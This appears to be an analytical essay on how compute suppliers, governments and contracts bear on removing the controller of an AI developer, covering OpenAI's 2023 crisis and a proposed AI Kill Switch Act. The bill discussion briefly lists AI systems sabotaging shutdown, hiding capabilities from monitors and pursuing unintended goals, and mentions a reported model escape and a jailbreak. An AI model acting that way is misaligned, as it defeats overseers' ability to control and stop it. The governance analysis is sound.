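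3. Leverage holders may refuse to enforce a valid dismissal. They may also act against a controller whom nobody has dismissed.
4. So leverage holders decide whether a controller stays or goes.

The first step is true if "bind" means "make her leave". An unenforced dismissal can still have legal consequences for her later, as it did for Allen Wu at Arm China. The second step leaves out the employees, who could enforce the dismissal by taking orders from the successor. The fourth is too strong, because someone who can stop the computers can't necessarily put anyone else in charge of them.

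The best real-world test is OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, when the company's only compute supplier disagreed with its board about who should be chief executive.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit, partly so that no big technology company would control advanced AI. In 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. Microsoft had promised at least $13 billion and ran all of OpenAI's computers, but had no seat on the board.

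On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the four, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did.

Altman's case shows that a valid dismissal can be reversed when the supplier, the staff and the investors all oppose it. It doesn't show whether cutting off compute would remove someone who refuses to leave, because Altman gave up the job and then negotiated to get it back.

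By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reports that Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow, and on Tuesday morning Microsoft publicly promised jobs to any who wanted them. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

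### Was it the compute?

Nadella could have made a bigger threat. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, pointed out during the crisis that Nadella could cut off OpenAI's compute and withhold Microsoft's next payment to it unless Altman returned. OpenAI could not easily have moved to another provider, because AI chips were scarce. It might have had a legal claim against Microsoft, but Kahn thought the damage would be done before OpenAI could get to court.

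No published evidence shows that Nadella made this threat. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated because of the crisis and read both companies' internal documents. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA calls Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events. It attributes the pressure on the board to Microsoft's job offers and the staff's petition, and says that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors. The CMA removed some passages at the companies' request, so the public version doesn't rule out a private threat, but the CMA would probably have reached a different conclusion if it had found one.

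Money and compute are also hard to separate. *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that much of Microsoft's latest investment took the form of cloud compute and was divided into instalments. Microsoft's executives reportedly considered using the unpaid portion as leverage. The research firm SemiAnalysis said it was unclear how much compute Microsoft had guaranteed to OpenAI.

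The other investors had no compute to withhold, but they could influence the staff. Some were negotiating to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Their threat to pull out gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back.

Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence of what changed the board's mind. He told the court in May 2026 that he reversed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He seems to have been more worried about losing the staff than about losing the servers.

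Compute still mattered indirectly, because it let Microsoft make a more attractive job offer than a rich company without chips could have. Microsoft had the chips the researchers would need, and Albergotti reported that it also had the right to keep running OpenAI's current models if the partnership broke down.

The offer also put pressure on people who didn't want to accept it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the petition only because she feared she and her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

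So the staff probably applied the decisive pressure, and Microsoft made their threat to leave much more believable. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. If the staff had backed the board, Nadella would have had to decide whether to threaten to cut off OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI would have had nowhere else to get it. A cutoff would also have hurt Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's models into its own products and was counting on future ones. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI, GeekWire reported.

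### Choosing the new board

Microsoft also tried to influence who would oversee Altman after his return. Altman consulted Nadella and two other Microsoft executives by text about possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He later acknowledged that this was because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. According to GeekWire, he testified that the board could have ignored his views.

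Neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, joined even though Microsoft's president had called him "too risky". This fits the CMA's finding that Microsoft's role in choosing the board was not decisive. When a lawyer asked Nadella what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had ignored its suggestions, he answered "None", according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft had no formal power to act, but it ran all of OpenAI's computers, so it was natural for Altman to ask whether it could "live with" the new board.

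In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders betray the nonprofit's purpose (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

### Courts need enforcers too

Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* No. 78 (1788) that courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and depend on the executive to carry out their rulings. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used soldiers to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. President Eisenhower eventually sent army paratroopers to escort them in. He could have refused, and the students might have had to wait for years, but the court had decided the case, not Eisenhower or the paratroopers.

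The same reasoning could apply to a cloud provider. If a court ruled for the board and ordered Amazon to lock out the old management, Amazon would be acting roughly as a marshal does. It might disagree with the ruling, but refusing would be contempt of court, so its ability to refuse is weak evidence about who really decides.

The comparison between a cloud provider and a marshal is much weaker before a court has ruled. A marshal has a duty to carry out judgments, but a cloud provider has no general duty to help a customer's board win an internal fight. Microsoft had no such duty in 2023, when it backed Sam Altman against OpenAI's board.

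Another difference is that a court can replace a marshal who refuses to serve an order, whereas only Amazon can easily hand over an Amazon account. The comparison also fails if the government wants the controller to stay, because a president who ignored the court would have as much power over the outcome as Eisenhower had in Little Rock.

### When no supplier can act alone

OpenAI now has several compute suppliers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that this gives it "resilience". If Nadella tried to force out OpenAI's chief executive today by cutting off Microsoft's compute, the company could keep running its most important services elsewhere. Anthropic has similar protection.

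Using several compute suppliers reduces the risk that one of them could choose who runs a leading developer, but it also makes it harder for a board to enforce a valid dismissal. Suppose a board asks four suppliers to act, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Otherwise, the controller keeps some of her machines, and she doesn't need many to run an existing model.

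The four suppliers are also less independent than they look if they all answer to the same government. A court or the Commerce Department could send orders to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle on the same day. Spreading work among American companies protects a controller from any one of them acting alone, but much less from the US government.

### Blocking a removal and carrying one out

The CMA based its decision on the distinction between "material influence" and "de facto control". A company has material influence over another if it can affect the other's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals, but has de facto control only if it can determine that policy. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but not control.

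Microsoft could veto OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but it had no right to choose OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company, and new funding from the investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI, but the companies' 2019 agreement required Microsoft's approval for the change.

Most leverage holders are in a similar position in a boardroom dispute. They can block a removal by continuing to serve the controller. Cutting her off would stop some of her computers but wouldn't put the board's chosen successor in charge. This seems to be the best reply to the four-step argument, and it applies well to utilities, chip makers and landlords.

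Someone who can cut off a developer's compute could do more than block the developer if they also have a copy of the model and can hire the people who know how to run it. In 2023, Microsoft had the computers, the right to use the models, and enough money to hire the staff. When Musk's lawyer asked about Microsoft's possible control of OpenAI, Nadella replied that the technology would not have disappeared if OpenAI had imploded. "We have agency," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft could probably have rebuilt much of OpenAI in-house and left the board in charge of a nearly empty company. A government that seized a developer's data centre, weights and keys could also do more than block.

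Several directors also lost their seats in the 2023 crisis. A party with leverage that can't choose who controls the AI may still be able to help force out the board that can. This kind of removal power is less direct than the one the argument describes, and perhaps more realistic.

A better fourth step would be that those who can cut the compute can often block a contested removal, and a few of them could carry one out. At OpenAI, the staff's threat to walk out gave them at least as strong a veto. If AI systems take over more of the staff's work, that threat will weaken and the veto held by those who can cut the compute will matter more.

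### Power that nobody checks

Even a veto can be objectionable if its holder answers to nobody. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could change his mind. Pettit adds that people in this position learn to flatter and to avoid giving offence.

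A compute supplier can influence a developer for years without mentioning a cutoff. OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft partly fits this description. In 2021, while the two were negotiating a new investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Many founders write such things to investors, but the CMA also found that Microsoft's control of compute let it put significant pressure on OpenAI and might have made OpenAI less willing to act independently.

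A supplier that can cut off a controller who is defying a valid dismissal can usually also cut off a controller whom everyone accepts, and the people who rely on her company's model. For Pettit, it matters whether those people have some control over how the supplier uses its power.

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian objects that the US government's order of June 2026, which made Anthropic withdraw two models, came with no published threshold, no independent review and no way to contest its scope. He had a stake in the outcome, since he is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which had been using one of the models to find bugs in Firefox. He also overstates the case a little, because a customer sued and a House committee questioned an official, though both happened after the models had gone offline.

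### Chokepoints

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how states gain this sort of power over people abroad. Global networks for payments or data tend to grow around a few hubs because it is efficient for everyone to use the same ones. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch others or to shut them out. Farrell and Newman call this exclusion the chokepoint effect.

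Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system most international banks use. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union. It did so again in 2018 under American pressure alone, even though the EU by then wanted to keep trading with Iran. Although SWIFT was European, its member banks needed access to the American financial system.

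AI compute has similar hubs, such as Nvidia, TSMC and the big cloud companies. The United States has some authority over nearly all of them, which makes it harder to say who holds removal power. Amazon might decide for itself whether to cut off a developer, or the US government might decide for it. An American board that persuaded the government would have much more help than one that persuaded Amazon. A foreign board's American suppliers might side with the US government in the dispute.

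Farrell and Newman also expect states and companies to look for ways around a chokepoint once somebody has used it. OpenAI spread its work among more suppliers after 2023, though probably more because it needed extra compute than because it feared Microsoft. It is fairly easy to find another cloud company but much harder to replace TSMC.

### Whom do they answer to?

The table covers the main leverage holders, with some of the other interests that might influence them.

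| Leverage holder | Answers to | Who has little or no say | Other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | American voters, Congress and courts | The other 96% of humanity | Buys AI for its armed forces, and has fought Anthropic over the terms |
| United Arab Emirates | Its ruling families | Most of its own residents, and everyone abroad | Wants American chips and invests in AI |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Their shareholders | Users and the wider public | Own stakes in AI developers and compete with them |
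| Google | Its two founders, who have about half the votes | Most of its other shareholders, as well as the public | Owns part of Anthropic and competes with it |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Nearly everyone else | Competes with its tenant, Anthropic |
| Nvidia and TSMC | Their shareholders, and the governments that regulate them | Users and the wider public | Sell to nearly every developer, and Nvidia has invested in OpenAI |

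The US government has the best claim to represent anyone, but it represents only Americans. The June order targeted foreigners, who could not vote against the officials responsible. A user in Lagos or Jakarta has even less influence over Amazon's board than over Congress, which holds public hearings.

Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders, so the company did not have to consider whether Altman's return was good for humanity. OpenAI's board, by contrast, was supposed to put humanity ahead of investors. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, described it as built to withstand investors' pressure (Piedmont Exedra).

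However, the public had not elected OpenAI's board either. Four directors made the decision, consulted hardly anyone and gave almost no public explanation. If the objection to Microsoft's role is that its power was unaccountable, the same objection applies to the directors, although they at least had a formal duty to the public.

### Suppliers with something to gain

Nobody expects a compute supplier to withdraw from a decision in which it has a financial stake, as a judge would have to. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's supplier, largest investor and competitor. Earlier that year Microsoft's president had told the company's board that its $13 billion investment might return $92 billion. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave for a competitor. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the directors he suggested had a background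 in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He may have been right, but his company had a great deal of money at stake in a quick return to business.

Anthropic's suppliers have similar conflicts of interest. Amazon, whose researchers found the weakness that led to the June order, also invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Musk, who claims a right to take back the machines that SpaceX leases to Anthropic, runs a rival developer. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg there was a 20% chance that the lease would end within two years, mainly because Musk might change his mind.

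Governments can hold grudges too. According to Rozenshtein, the US government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the June order vindicated the Pentagon's earlier decision to break with Anthropic. This makes the government's judgement harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the government acted out of spite.

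These conflicts can also discourage whoever can cut off the compute from intervening. A supplier often has a reason not to act against the person running a paying customer, so a board trying to remove a defiant controller is more likely to face a supplier that does nothing.

### Why accept this power anyway?

The best argument for letting those who can cut off compute hold removal power is that the alternative might be worse. If a controller defies the one body entitled to dismiss her and nobody can cut off her compute, she could keep control of a very powerful AI system for as long as her staff and money last. Amazon and the US government have mixed motives, but courts, shareholders or voters can put some pressure on them.

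Those who can cut off compute will have this power whether or not anyone approves, as long as developers depend on other people's chips and data centres. A supplier that stays out of a dispute still affects the outcome, because whoever controls the AI keeps access to the machines. The power to stop an AI system is usually less dangerous than the power to direct it. A supplier that wrongly cuts off a developer can do serious harm, but it can often restore service within days.

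Some people who run AI companies accept part of this. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, as long as there were safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He was writing about dangerous models, but the argument for safeguards is at least as strong when the government helps decide who runs a company.

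No leverage holder is known to have helped a board remove the controller of a leading AI developer. Microsoft helped to reverse a dismissal, and the US government issued its June order for its own purposes. Two cases are too few to predict much, but they give little reason to assume that leverage holders will side with whoever has the formal power to remove the controller.

It therefore matters whose decision the leverage holder is carrying out. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet, with instructions to return it only at a day's notice. The friend interferes when he keeps the key, but he doesn't dominate the man, because the man set the terms himself. A company could tell its cloud provider in advance to follow the board, or a court, if the chief executive refuses to go. A provider that followed those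 instructions would have a good argument that it wasn't dominating the company, but one that decided for itself who was fit to run the company would not, even if it chose well.

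## What could make this power answerable?

Any rule for leverage holders has to get a cloud provider or government to act when the formal remover has validly dismissed a controller, and to leave her alone when nobody has. These aims conflict, because most changes that help to enforce a valid dismissal also help to enforce a bogus one.

Suppose a cloud provider agrees to lock out a chief executive once outside certifiers, such as law firms, confirm that the board validly dismissed her. Each certifier rejects 10% of valid dismissals and accepts 5% of invalid ones. The table is based on these invented rates and on the assumption that the certifiers' errors are independent.

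| Certifiers who must agree | Valid dismissals rejected | Invalid dismissals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three certifiers to agree protects the controller very well, but leaves the board without help in more than a quarter of valid cases. Requiring only two of the three protects the controller better than a single certifier would, and also helps the board in more valid cases. Much of that advantage would disappear if all three certifiers relied on the same forged minutes.

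### What would trigger an order under the AI Kill Switch Act?

Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security an explicit power to order an AI system shut down. The bill would apply to a company that runs an AI system and offers it to others, if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

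The second condition leaves a gap, because a defiant controller could stop offering the model to anyone else and keep it for her own use. The Secretary could change the definition to cover her, but only by making a new rule.

The bill mostly binds developers rather than their suppliers. A cloud company that resells a developer's model might also be covered if it earns enough from the model. The Secretary could then order it to stop selling the model, but probably not to stop renting machines to the developer.

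The Secretary may give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
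- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the escape of OpenAI's model and the episode in June when Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). The bill doesn't clearly cover either. OpenAI said its incident happened during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, and the bill exempts structured testing. The jailbreak that alarmed officials in June was a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards, and nobody has reported that it led to any of the four kinds of incident the bill covers.

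Defying a dismissal isn't on the list either, so a controller who refuses to leave, and whose model does what she intends, has caused no covered incident. A board might still be able to use the bill, because it doesn't say who has to give the "lawful instruction" to shut down. If a court had ruled that the board's appointee speaks for the company, the appointee could order a shutdown, and the old chief executive would be interfering with a lawful instruction if she countermanded it.

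This would be an odd route, since the appointee would be asking the government to stop the system she hopes to take over. But it would help her in one way, because the company must preserve the model weights after an order, and the old chief executive would break the law by deleting them.

### Who checks the Secretary?

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary has to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the order.

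The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, so a shutdown could last for months unless the judges suspended it early.

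The Secretary must report each order to Congress, with the determination behind it, but again there is no deadline. The company has to notify its users where practicable, so the public would probably hear about an order quickly. But the public might never see much of the evidence, because freedom of information laws would not cover the nonpublic material that companies submit under the Act.

This is still much better than what happened in June, when Anthropic got a letter without reasons and there was no published standard. However, the bill leaves in place the export powers that Commerce used, so an official who couldn't show a covered incident could send another export letter.

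### Is $20 million a day enough?

A company that defies an order could face a civil fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance to be heard. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so the maximum fine would take about 11% of it. If Anthropic obeyed a full shutdown, it would lose most of that revenue and still owe many of its compute bills, so it would be much better off financially paying the fine.

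A fine of $20 million a day would still hurt Anthropic. It would have more than quadrupled the company's operating loss of $567 million that quarter. The smallest company under the Act has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A maximum set as a share of revenue would make more sense, because a fixed sum has the least effect on the largest developers.

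A defiant controller has a further reason to disregard the cost, because the company pays it. If the board eventually removes her, her successor inherits the bill.

The bill's other remedy is more promising. The Secretary can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can sue in a federal district court for "appropriate relief", which would normally include an injunction. The bill itself contains no criminal penalties, but a controller who ignored an injunction could go to jail for contempt.

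### Will it pass?

The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November and will control the House next year.

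Feldgoise and colleagues list S. 5417, a Senate bill, among recent proposals to require kill switches. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have let the companies decide whether to use the switch. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked it and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy's bill would be useless against a defiant controller, because she would decide whether to use the switch.

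Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor can direct state agencies this way, but imposing new duties on companies would normally require legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill threatens the order's oversight plans more than the kill switch. One of its two sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep the more protective state laws.

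A British proposal came closer to what a board would need because it covered suppliers. Computer Weekly reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres as well as AI models in an emergency. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government had since rejected calls for a kill switch.

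### The case against a mandated switch

Lieu's bill gives reasonably good answers to two of the three questions Klaassen and Frazier raised. The Secretary gives the order, and the bill lists what the company may have to do, from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system.

It does much worse on the third, which is when a shutdown is justified. The definition of loss of control contains no minimum level of harm. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files because it misunderstood its task is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Such mistakes are common, so a Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company could probably find a covered incident. The proportionality rule should prevent a full shutdown over something so small, but a court might take months to rule that it does.

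Other critics worry about attackers. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, warns that the switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls the switch a backdoor like the one in the Clipper Chip, in which researchers found a serious flaw in 1994. It concedes that the comparison is limited because the Clipper Chip exposed people's messages, while a kill switch would only take a service offline. It also objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a system is, and that foreign governments won't want AI that Washington can turn off.

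The backdoor argument seems overstated for models that run on a developer's own or rented servers. These developers can already stop serving a model, as Anthropic did within hours in June. Under the bill, they would have to keep that ability, but officials would not get a way to shut models down remotely. The argument would be much stronger if the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which writes the detailed rules, required a switch that outsiders could operate.

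An easier attack is to forge the order. Someone who could convince a developer's night staff that Homeland Security wanted a shutdown wouldn't need to break into anything. A board's instructions to a cloud provider could be forged too, so the provider needs a way to check that they came from the board.

### Writing the duty into a contract

A board can have the company agree with its suppliers now, without waiting for Congress, on what they will do after a dismissal. Lenders have used this sort of agreement for decades. Banks that finance a power station or toll road often obtain "step-in rights" from the companies the project depends on. If the operator gets into trouble, those companies must warn the banks before cancelling their contracts, allow time to fix the problem, and accept a replacement operator.

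Britain's railways show how this can work with rented equipment. Train operators mostly lease their trains, and the government has required agreements that let the leases pass to the next operator. In June 2018 it replaced Virgin Trains East Coast, which was losing money, with a publicly owned company. The leased trains kept running under the new management. Virgin did not refuse to leave, so replacing it was easier than removing a controller who resists.

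An even closer model is the three-way agreement that American lenders sign with a borrowing company and its bank. The company uses its account as normal until the lender sends the bank a notice, and from then on the bank follows only the lender's instructions. Banks are willing to sign because they don't have to judge whether the company has defaulted.

A clause for cloud accounts could combine these ideas:

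1. The board votes to dismiss the chief executive and sends the vote to three certifiers named in the contract.
2. As soon as one of them confirms that the vote followed the company's charter, the provider freezes the account. Customers still get answers from the model, but nobody can copy or delete the weights or change the administrators.
3. The provider notifies both sides. The chief executive has two days to object to an arbitrator whom the parties chose when they signed.
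4. The arbitrator has ten days to decide a single question, which is whether the board validly dismissed her.
5. If she loses or doesn't object, and a second certifier has confirmed the vote, the provider gives the administrator account to her successor. Otherwise it lifts the freeze.

The two thresholds resolve much of the conflict between the two aims. With the invented figures above, a rule that required only one of three certifiers to confirm a dismissal would miss almost no valid dismissals but would accept about one invalid attempt in seven.

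The board can set a low threshold for a freeze but needs a higher one for a handover, because a mistaken freeze lasts less than two weeks and customers barely notice it, while a mistaken handover could be permanent.

The arbitrator's ten-day limit is short but not unreasonable. In British building disputes, an adjudicator normally has 28 days, and the decision binds both sides until a court or arbitrator makes a final ruling. A similar rule here would let the losing side go to court later without delaying the handover.

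The clause would also have to bar the provider from suspending the company because of who runs it unless the certifiers had acted, though the provider could still suspend it for not paying. Neither side could sue the provider for following the procedure. If the provider ignored a valid certificate, the successor could ask a court to order it to comply. Damages alone might not be enough, because a provider that preferred the old chief executive might be willing to pay them.

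### Where a clause would fall short

The chief executive negotiates these contracts, and she has little reason to ask for a clause that makes her easier to remove. The board, or investors with enough bargaining power, would have to insist on it. They would also need a term barring her from amending it without the board's consent. Even then, she could gradually move the company's work to a provider that hadn't agreed to such a clause, unless the board had to approve large new compute contracts.

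All four main suppliers would need to sign contracts committing them to help. If a contract raised each supplier's chance of helping from 80% to 98%, the chance that all four help would rise from 41% to 92%. Because each supplier would sign separately with its own customer, this would look much less like an illegal boycott than if the four rivals agreed among themselves to cut off a customer.

The freeze won't recover weights that the controller copied before the vote, and the successor can't use weights that only the controller can decrypt. A clause also wouldn't stop staff from leaving. Even with one, OpenAI's directors would probably have lost in November 2023, because the employees threatened to leave. The clause would also help a bad board as much as a good one, because the arbitrator decides only whether the dismissal was valid, not whether it was wise.

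Google and SpaceX can't sign a contract with themselves. Their boards could put the administrator accounts and keys under a separate officer who reports to the directors, but the boards would still be relying on company employees.

### Can a treaty bind a host state?

A host state can override a contract on its own territory. If the government in Abu Dhabi told a local operator to keep serving a dismissed controller, the operator would probably obey, whatever it had signed.

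The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, would help a little. It generally requires courts in some 170 countries, including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, to enforce foreign arbitration awards. An arbitrator's ruling for the board's appointee might therefore be easier to enforce abroad than a Delaware judgment. But courts can refuse on grounds of public policy, and some countries don't let arbitrators decide who holds office in a company.

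A treaty written for the purpose could go further. The host state would promise to recognise within a few days a ruling from a named court or tribunal, and to give the successor access to the data centre. It would also promise not to cut off or seize the site over a leadership dispute without such a ruling.

The Cape Town Convention of 2001, which covers aircraft finance, is a useful precedent. Member states agree to help the owners of leased planes get them back from airlines that default. In return, those states' airlines can often borrow more cheaply. Russia joined, and for about a decade it had good reason to comply. Then in 2022 Western sanctions forced foreign owners to end their leases, and Russia let its airlines re-register the planes at home. More than 400 aircraft, worth around $10 billion, stayed there, and no court could send anyone to retrieve them. The owners have recovered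 part of their losses through settlements and insurance, and Russian airlines have struggled to get spare parts.

A host state that kept an AI data centre would be in a weaker position in one respect than a state that kept planes, because AI chips lose their relative value much faster. If the host could get no more chips, its share of the world's AI compute would halve about every nine months, just as a developer's would. A government that wants to stay in the AI business should therefore value future deliveries more than the machines it could seize today. This reasoning fails if the government thinks the model already running in the data centre will give it a decisive advantage, or if another supplier will replace the lost deliveries.

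### What the published treaty proposals would add

Several published proposals for international AI agreements rely on controlling compute, but they aim to prevent dangerous AI development and don't address who runs a company. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Judging by Anthropic's account of its recent training runs, that training limit would rule out most frontier work.

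Such a treaty would help a board mainly through its monitoring. If inspectors knew where the large clusters were, a dismissed controller would find it very hard to set up again somewhere else. A limit of 16 chips might even catch a site that only ran an existing model, which a limit aimed at training would miss. The treaty would still need a separate rule on whose dismissals count, and states would find that much harder to agree on than a number of chips. China is unlikely to promise to enforce the decisions of American boards unless the United States does the same for Chinese companies.

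Shared keys for chip licences could make such promises harder to break, because the other states could let the chips stop working if the host broke them. Without shared keys, those states would have to rely on sanctions and refusing deliveries.

The United States has most of the world's AI compute and is the hardest host country to hold to international law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that it had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and backing rebels there. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute. Other countries could withhold supplies such as Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chips and Korean memory, but this would take months or years to put pressure on the United States and would hurt their own companies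 in the meantime.
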